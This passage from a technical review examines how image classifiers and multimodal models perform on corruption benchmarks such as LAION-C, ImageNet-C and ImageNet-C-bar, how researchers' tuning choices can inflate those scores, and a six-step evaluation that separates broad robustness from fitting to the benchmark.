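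LAION-C and ImageNet-C still rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, so the two benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Much of what makes a model do well on familiar corruptions therefore seems to help on unfamiliar ones too. General model quality probably accounts for part of this agreement.

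### Fine-tuning on the test distortions

Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them. They fine-tuned a large transformer, originally trained on LAION, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the LAION-C distortions applied. For each distortion, the table compares its accuracy with that of the best of 18 models without this training and that of the best human observer.

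| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best other result without fine-tuning | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% |

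The extra training raised average accuracy on the corruption benchmark from 57% to 88%, well above every model without it. At the highest intensity of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. This is direct evidence that a model can be fitted to a corruption benchmark. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed (99.8% to 99.2%), too little to show the fitting.

The exact gains on two distortions are uncertain because the paper's summary figures do not match its breakdown by intensity. The breakdown implies an average rise from 45% to 61% on Stickers and from 12% to 90% on Geometric Shapes.

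The fine-tuning used all six distortions, and Li and colleagues report no test on any other kind. The experiment shows how much training on the test's own algorithms can raise a score, but not whether the model became more robust to anything else. Training on five distortions and testing on the sixth would have measured that. Li and colleagues suspect that the model learned cues people would not use, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

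### Models that match people without fine-tuning

The results without fine-tuning are evidence that web-trained models are robust to more than what they have already seen. The best model, EVA, averaged 67.5%. People averaged 47.0%, or 55.2% counting only the best observer on each distortion. People and models were close on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, but models were far ahead on the other three. If the training data really did not include these distortions, the models generalised substantially.

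Some of EVA's robustness may come from related training. The model learned partly by predicting the content of hidden image patches, which Li and colleagues suggest could help with covered objects.

The comparison with people also has limits. Participants had a time limit, and each saw only two of the distortions, so the best observer on each comes from a group of about six. When stickers covered nearly the whole object, some models still chose the right category, probably from the background. That raises accuracy without showing that they recognised the object. People and models also tended to fail on different pictures. Their agreement on errors never rose far above 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

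### Recent vision models

Current vision models do far better on ImageNet-C than networks trained only on ImageNet. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.2% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 46.5% (an error of 53.5%) with its best method. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error score of 19.6 for a model that learned from web images without captions. The paper left each pretrained model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its features.

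| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error score | ImageNet-R accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 91.1% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 92.2% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81.1% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 85.2% | 71.9% |

Neither accuracy on ordinary pictures nor web-scale training alone can explain these differences. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on ordinary pictures, but its corruption score is ten points worse. The training method may matter, because DINO-type models usually learn by matching cropped, blurred and recoloured copies of the same picture. They would then have been trained on disturbances like those in the test, even if their web pictures contained none.

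ImageNet-C is also a poor predictor of how these models perform under natural shifts. DINOv2 beats SigLIP 2 on corruptions but is 11 points less accurate on ImageNet-R and 12 points less on ObjectNet.

Synthetic corruptions can still help predict failures on individual pictures. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print. For each picture that a model classified correctly in its original form, they averaged the model's confidence in the right answer over nine corruption types at two severities. The 20% of pictures with the lowest averages included 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. The 20% with the lowest confidence on the uncorrupted picture included 58% and 36%.

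Corruption responses therefore give some extra information about real image capture, even for models that may have trained on similar corruptions. This information is useful for choosing which pictures to test, but it doesn't show that improving the corruption score with a defence will prevent the failures.

### Multimodal models

The general-purpose multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2% on LAION-C, both above the human average. These models date from 2024, and the strongest multimodal models of 2026 appear to have no published LAION-C or ImageNet-C scores.

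Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested newer open models on questions about pictures altered by 49 types of image change. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on seeing the picture, between 64% and 90% of the mild corruptions lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The worst changes lowered it by 26 to 34 points. Strong darkening lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity.

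Exposure could explain part of this pattern, since dark photographs are common on the web and upside-down ones are rare. But frosted-glass blur, elastic distortion and zoom blur, which are among the fifteen standard ImageNet-C types, still harmed performance. Web-scale training has therefore not made all fifteen equally easy for models, perhaps because they are not equally familiar.

Small losses can also be misleading when a model barely needs the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder reasoning questions, one version of Qwen3-VL scored 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without them, a gain of 7.1 points. The most harmful corruption lowered its score by 7.4 points, which is small compared with the losses on MMBench but more than the entire gain from seeing the pictures. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each loss by the model's gain from having the pictures.

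Spectral tests of multimodal models exist, but they differ from CIFAR-10/100-F. *Same Answer, Different Representations* measured how noise in chosen frequency bands changes a model's answers. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead measured whether a model can detect such noise. They showed eight open models noise patterns restricted to one frequency band, asked whether a pattern was visible, and varied its contrast $c$. For each frequency they fitted the probability of a "yes" with

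$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the position and steepness of the curve. Sensitivity is one divided by the contrast at which $P(c)$ reaches 50%.

No model matched human sensitivity in both shape and scale. The correlation with the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and both extremes came from Qwen2.5-VL, at two different sizes. Rewording the question also changed the results, so this measurement is less stable than a classifier's error rate. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that the sensitivity curves help predict accuracy on frequency-filtered pictures. But a model could be good at detecting a noise pattern and still be bad at recognising an object behind it.

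If these models were tested on CIFAR-10/100-F itself, a low score could also reflect enlargement of the images instead of the added frequencies. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so they would normally need enlarging first, and a resampling change called "upsample" was among the most harmful in VLM-RobustBench. A spectral benchmark made from full-size photographs would avoid this problem.

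## How tuning to a benchmark happens, and an evaluation that detects it

Models trained on web data encounter corruptions by accident, but developers can also fit a defence to a test through their own choices. The extreme case is training on the test's corruption types. For example, fine-tuning on the LAION-C distortions raised average accuracy on that benchmark from 57% to 88%. Researchers usually avoid this, but they may still look at benchmark scores when deciding which augmentations to use, how strong to make them and which training run to report. Each of these decisions can raise the score without making the network more robust to anything else.

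### How test information reaches a defence

Researchers can choose augmentations that resemble the test without access to the test pictures. Anyone who has seen the noise and blur in examples from ImageNet-C can pick operations that produce something similar under another name. The resemblance can also be accidental, as with the overlaid, shifted copies that gave a network practice on motion blur. Mintun and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should treat an augmentation that resembles a test corruption as carefully as one that duplicates it.

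Developers can also adjust a defence's strength, or the weight of a loss, until the test score peaks. Experiments on adversarial attacks show the harm this can do. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against several strengths of an attack that limits how far each pixel value may change, then tested them on that attack and six others. Each score is a network's accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that same attack.

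| Training strength | Ordinary accuracy | Score on the training attack | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who tuned the strength on the training attack would choose 16, but 4 gives the best results against the other attacks. The fall in ordinary accuracy may explain part of the decline in the last column, but probably not all of it. Networks trained on a different attack, which limits the total size of the change, scored 50.5 on the same six attacks with an ordinary accuracy of only 68.3%.

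Picking the best of many training runs raises a score even when every run uses the same settings. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $s$, and the variation is roughly normal, the expected advantage of the best of $k$ runs over the average run is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}]-\text{mean}\approx m_k\,s,\qquad m_5=1.16,\quad m_{20}=1.87,\quad m_{100}=2.51$$

AugMix's ImageNet-C error had a standard deviation of 0.7 points over five runs by Mintun and colleagues. Reporting only the best of 20 such runs would make the method look about 1.3 points better than it is. The effect can be larger for other defences. For example, the gain from Yang and colleagues' filter-selection method on ResNet-18 ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 points over eight runs. The same selection can happen across a field if many teams try ideas and publish mainly those that score well on the shared benchmark.

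Finally, a team may publish a defence together with its own benchmark. The two can match without any tuning if the team based both on the same idea of what matters. FourierMix and CIFAR-10/100-F, for example, both scale their disturbances to the picture's spectrum. Adjusting the benchmark's settings, such as its noise strengths, after seeing results could also favour the defence. Nothing in Sun and colleagues' account suggests that they did this. Mintun and colleagues ruled it out for C-bar by fixing their selection procedure in advance.

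### What developers disclose about their settings

Published accounts differ in how much detail they give about these choices. AutoAugment's search used only ordinary validation images, while BIRD's development relied partly on corrupted ones.

Sun and colleagues list FourierMix's settings in detail but explain only some of them. They chose a very wide distribution for the phase shifts to make the training images more varied, a reason that does not depend on test scores. They give no reason for the consistency loss weight $\lambda$, which is eight times as large for CIFAR-10 as for ImageNet. This difference looks like the result of tuning, but the tuning could have used ordinary validation images.

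Results on corrupted images did influence other parts of the training recipe. Sun and colleagues left out input normalisation, a standard step that rescales pixel values before they reach the network, because it lowers certified robustness on corrupted data. They don't specify which corrupted data showed this. The change seems to apply to every method they trained, so it shouldn't favour FourierMix.

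Sun and colleagues built FourierMix to correct a weakness they had found on CIFAR-10-C. This is a normal way to do research, but it means that CIFAR-10-C was not a held-out test for FourierMix.

CIFAR-10-C-bar is a better candidate, although its corruptions also suit FourierMix's design. Sun and colleagues found that most of them are concentrated at low and middle frequencies, which is how they explain FourierMix's larger gains there than on CIFAR-10-C.

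Some methods use test pictures openly. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using unlabelled pictures from the conditions it will be tested on. Sun and colleagues tried two such methods, adapting the network to 500 pictures of each corruption type before certifying it on that type. The average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C fell slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356 with one method and 0.357 with the other. They suggest that 500 pictures were too few. Access to test data doesn't guarantee a better score, but a fair comparison should still separate adapted networks from those without such access.

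### How much choosing settings on the test can add

Evidence on the size of this effect comes from domain generalisation, a neighbouring field. Developers there train a classifier on several collections of data, called domains, and test it on a domain that was not in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they chose the best combination in three different ways:

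- by accuracy on validation pictures from the training domains
- by leaving out each training domain in turn and averaging the accuracy on the omitted ones
- by accuracy on validation pictures from the test domain itself, which they call oracle selection

The choice of rule mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. The table compares plain training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to learn features that support the same classifier in every domain.

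| How the settings were chosen | Plain training | IRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
| Leaving out one training domain | 34.2% | 36.3% | +2.1 |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 |

On Colored MNIST, if a paper compared IRM with oracle selection to plain training without it, IRM would appear 18.2 points better. Using oracle selection for both reduces the advantage to 11.7 points, and selecting on only the training domains for both removes it. Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Averaged over all seven datasets, oracle selection raised plain training from 67.0% to 68.9%, and no method beat plain training by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

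Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its developers specify how to choose its settings. They accept oracle selection as a research tool if researchers label the results clearly and limit access to the test domain. In their study, they used the test domain only to choose among each method's 20 finished networks, not to decide when to stop training.

They also found that a weak baseline can produce an apparent gain. Their plain training beat earlier published results on four datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. A defence should therefore be compared with a baseline that has been tuned as much as the defence.

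Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also restrict augmentations that reproduce the difference between training and test domains. They do not allow rotation as an augmentation in Rotated MNIST, because its domains differ only in the angle of the digits. A spectral benchmark has a similar problem, because developers know in advance that it tests disturbances at chosen frequencies.

### Reusing test images and reusing corruption types

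Researchers have tuned networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures for years, which could have produced networks that do well on those particular pictures and no others. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by repeating the process that created each dataset. They collected 2,000 new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then divided the change in a network's error into three parts:

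$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Here $L$ is the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of pictures they come from. The adaptivity term covers overfitting through reuse, the distribution term covers any systematic difference between the old and new pictures, and the sampling term covers chance variation in the new set.

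Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These drops are too large to be chance, since the sampling error for 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. Newer networks kept their lead and usually lost less than older ones. They should have lost more if reusing the old test set had caused the drops, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.1 on the new ImageNet pictures.

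Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures are slightly harder and that overfitting through reuse is an unlikely explanation. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet set, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Their first replication, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found smaller drops for newer networks. Neither result rules out a little overfitting shared by all the networks, since that would lower their accuracy without changing their ranking.

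These findings do not extend to corruption types. The 750,000 corrupted pictures in CIFAR-10-C come from only 10,000 originals and 15 corruption types. New photographs with the same corruptions would test whether a defence had overfitted to the pictures, but not whether it had overfitted to Gaussian noise or motion blur.

The same kind of comparison is much less reassuring for corruption types. Across the ordinary ImageNet network and the seven defences that Mintun and colleagues tested, a straight-line fit gives 0.54 points of improvement on ImageNet-C-bar for each point on ImageNet-C. The ranking also changes, with Patch Gaussian falling from fifth to seventh of the eight. However, Mintun and colleagues deliberately chose corruptions unlike the originals, whereas Recht and colleagues tried to match the original pictures. The low slope therefore reflects both any tuning to the fifteen types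 and the ordinary difficulty of generalising to different ones.

### Separate corruption types for validation and testing

Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruption robustness as a second learning problem on top of classification, with augmentations as the training examples and corruption types as the test examples. These datasets are tiny, since several defences use only about ten basic transformations and ImageNet-C has only 15 corruption types. Standard practice with so few examples would be to keep separate corruption types for validation and testing. Developers would choose augmentations and settings using the validation types, and would use the test types only after finishing the defence. Both sets of corruptions could be applied to the same photographs.

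The split should put similar corruption types in the same set. If shot noise were in the validation set and Gaussian noise in the test set, tuning on one would largely be tuning on the other. Mintun and colleagues ask for dissimilar types in the two sets, which rules out using the four extra ImageNet-C types for validation. One could group corruptions by their effects on a network's features, or by how much training on one helps with another, and then assign whole groups to validation or testing.

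A similar rule already exists for adversarial attacks. A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) provides 19 attacks. It reserves eight for the test, and developers may not use these while building a defence. The other eleven are for tuning and more extensive checks. The final score is the average accuracy over the eight test attacks.

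The reserved attacks changed which defence looked best. One ResNet-50 network was trained against attacks with a limit on each pixel's change, and another against attacks with a limit on the total change. Against attacks with the per-pixel limit, the first network had 38.9% accuracy and the second 34.1%. On the eight reserved attacks the order reversed, with 10.0% for the first and 13.9% for the second. The two networks had similar accuracy on unattacked images (54.5% and 56.1%), so a difference in general quality is unlikely to explain the reversal.

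The comparison with corruption benchmarks has limits because these attacks search for the most harmful version of each disturbance, so the useful precedent is the rule for withholding tests rather than the scores. DeepAugment with AugMix, one of the strongest defences on ImageNet-C, reached only 1.8% on the reserved attacks, against 1.0% for ordinary training in the same comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues found that ImageNet-C scores correlate with performance on random versions of their attacks, but the optimised versions behave more like standard adversarial attacks.

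Validation types also don't guarantee good choices. The closest equivalent in domain generalisation is to choose settings by leaving out one training domain at a time. Plain training averaged 63.8% with that rule, against 67.0% when settings were chosen on validation pictures from all the training domains. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST, where the omitted domain could be a poor guide to the test domain. Validation corruptions could likewise favour settings that don't suit the test corruptions. The test score would still be fair, because a bad choice of settings would lower it.

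### The corruption type as the unit of sampling

Most reported uncertainty in this field covers variation across training runs or test images. A claim about robustness to new corruptions also depends on which corruption types the test includes. AugMix's results on ImageNet-C-bar, from Mintun and colleagues, show how much the choice of corruption types matters.

| Corruption type | Ordinary error | AugMix error | Gain (points) |
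|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise samples | 68.6% | 43.2% | 25.4 |
| Single-frequency waves | 79.0% | 67.4% | 11.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 76.3% | 8.4 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 39.2% | 3.6 |
| Checkerboards | 49.4% | 46.1% | 3.3 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 32.4% | 1.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 76.4% | 0.3 |
| Sparkles | 32.4% | 32.3% | 0.1 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 72.2% | −0.5 |
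| Brown noise | 37.5% | 38.8% | −1.3 |

The mean gain is 5.28 points, but the median is only 2.6. The gains have a standard deviation of 8.17, so treating the ten types as a random sample gives a 95% interval of

$$\bar g\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=5.28\pm2.26\times\frac{8.17}{\sqrt{10}}=5.28\pm5.84$$

or about −0.6 to 11.1. By contrast, the average errors varied by only 0.2 points between training runs. With five runs of each method, that gives an interval of about 5.0 to 5.6. AugMix's gain on these ten types is therefore well established, while its average gain on other types like them could be anywhere from nothing to twice as large.

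The same calculation for other results shows that the width varies a good deal:

| Comparison | Mean gain | Median gain | 95% interval over types |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix over ordinary training, ImageNet-C-bar | 5.3 | 2.6 | −0.6 to 11.1 |
| The same without blue noise samples | 3.0 | 1.9 | −0.3 to 6.4 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix over ordinary training, ImageNet-C-bar | 9.4 | 3.4 | 0.2 to 18.6 |
| AugMix over Patch Gaussian, ImageNet-C-bar | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 to 8.0 |
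| AugMix over ordinary training, CIFAR-10-C-bar | 11.1 | 8.9 | 3.9 to 18.4 |

Leaving out blue noise lowers AugMix's mean gain by more than two points but barely changes the lower end of the interval, because blue noise had the largest gain and accounted for most of the spread. The evidence for AugMix is much stronger on CIFAR-10, where it improved nine of the ten types and the interval is well above zero.

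FourierMix shows a similar contrast between datasets. With the hierarchical consistency loss (HCR), its certified radius on CIFAR-10-C-bar averages 0.026 more than AugMix's, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.033. On ImageNet-C-bar, its average advantage over Gaussian augmentation is 0.019 when both use the Jensen–Shannon loss (JSD), but the interval runs from −0.024 to 0.063 and the median is slightly negative. Sun and colleagues give a single value for each method and corruption type, so these intervals reflect variation between corruption types but not between training runs. An unusually good run could raise all ten results, and the interval would not show this.

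These intervals are also rough because they are based on only ten types, and the formula works best when the gains are roughly symmetrical, which AugMix's are not. Some of the types are similar, such as brown, plasma and Perlin noise, which all produce cloudy patterns, so the test contains fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

Most importantly, Mintun and colleagues chose types unlike those in ImageNet-C instead of sampling at random, so the interval doesn't have a 95% chance of containing AugMix's average gain on corruptions in everyday use. It does show how strongly the result depends on the choice of types.

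Methods that don't assume a particular distribution lead to a similar conclusion. Under random sampling, the range from the second-smallest to the second-largest gain, −0.5 to 11.6, would contain the true median about 98% of the time. If gains varied as much as these do, a benchmark would need 65 to 70 independent types to narrow the interval for the mean to about two points either side. With all 30 types that Mintun and colleagues built, the margin would be about three points.

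### An evaluation in six steps

A test of a spectral defence should distinguish broad robustness from fitting to the benchmark, better ordinary accuracy, other training changes, and luck. The steps below combine the precautions from these studies with controls for problems specific to FourierMix.

1. Freeze the defence. Developers choose the augmentations, strengths, loss weights and stopping rule using ordinary validation pictures and validation corruption types only. They record the choices before running the test, and give the baseline the same number of trials.
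2. Test on the original spectral family, on unlike families and on natural shifts. The unlike families should include blur, occlusion and geometric changes as well as added patterns. The natural shifts should include some that mainly alter image quality, such as real blur or sensor noise.
3. Compare networks at equal ordinary accuracy. Developers can train several baselines and use the one that matches the defence on ordinary pictures, or calculate effective robustness from a larger group of networks. For certified classifiers they should match both accuracy and certified radius on ordinary pictures, since a network can gain radius merely by becoming more confident.
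4. Remove the spectral component but keep the consistency loss and the amount of computation. For FourierMix this means replacing the amplitude and phase changes while leaving the geometric transformations, the six predictions per training picture and the length of training unchanged. A second control could add random patterns of the same overall strength but with a different spectrum.
5. Report every corruption type separately, along with the mean, the median and an interval over types. A reader can then see whether one or two types produce most of the gain.
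6. Repeat the whole process with new training seeds. The repetition should include the search for settings, as in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, which they ran three times from the beginning. Otherwise a lucky search can look like a better method.

Steps 5 and 6 address different sources of uncertainty. If gains vary between types with variance $\sigma_T^2$, between seeds with variance $\sigma_S^2$, and between particular combinations of the two with variance $\sigma_{TS}^2$, the variance of the average over $T$ types and $S$ seeds is

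$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar g)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{TS}^2}{TS}$$

Adding seeds does not change the first term. We would learn little more about AugMix's performance on new corruptions by training it a hundred times than by training it five times, because its performance varies much more between corruption types than between seeds.

Sun and colleagues did parts of this evaluation, including a comparison of FourierMix and AugMix with the same consistency loss. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the spectral component, because AugMix also differs from FourierMix in its other operations. FourierMix without its amplitude and phase changes would be a better control.

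### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation predicts for a defence that scores well on its own spectral benchmark. Several explanations will often apply to the same real result.

| Explanation | New seeds, original family | Unlike families, and natural shifts in image quality | At equal ordinary accuracy | Spectral component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad invariance from spectral training | Gain remains | Similar gains on most types | Gain remains | Gain shrinks on every family |
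| Benchmark fitting | Gain remains | Little gain, except on types that resemble the training disturbances | Gain remains mainly on the original family | Gain shrinks mainly on the original family |
| Better on ordinary pictures | Gain remains | Gains only as large as ordinary accuracy predicts | Gain disappears | Gain shrinks only if ordinary accuracy falls |
| Consistency loss or extra computation | Gain remains | Gains may be broad | Gain may remain | Gain hardly changes |
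| Lucky choice of run or settings | Gain shrinks or disappears | Small, inconsistent gains | Gain shrinks with new runs | No consistent change |

A gain from the consistency loss could still be general robustness, but the spectral augmentation would have contributed little to it.

Some outcomes would remain ambiguous. A defence might improve on every kind of added pattern but not on blur, occlusion or geometric changes. Whether this counts as fitting to the benchmark depends on how broadly developers define the benchmark's family, so they should define the families before testing.

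A gain might also disappear when developers remove either the spectral component or the consistency loss. The gain then depends on both together, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. FourierMix's CIFAR results suggest such an interaction, since its lead over AugMix is small without a consistency loss and larger with one.

Failure on natural shifts is hard to interpret if the shift also changes the objects or scenes. Success on a dissimilar family of corruptions can overstate robustness if those corruptions turn out to resemble the training images, as brown and plasma noise may have done for FourierMix on ImageNet. Measuring the distance between the corruptions and the training images before the test would reduce this risk, though the measure can miss a resemblance, as it did with blue noise.

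An interval over types that includes zero, like AugMix's on ImageNet-C-bar, is also inconclusive, and narrowing it would take more corruption types.
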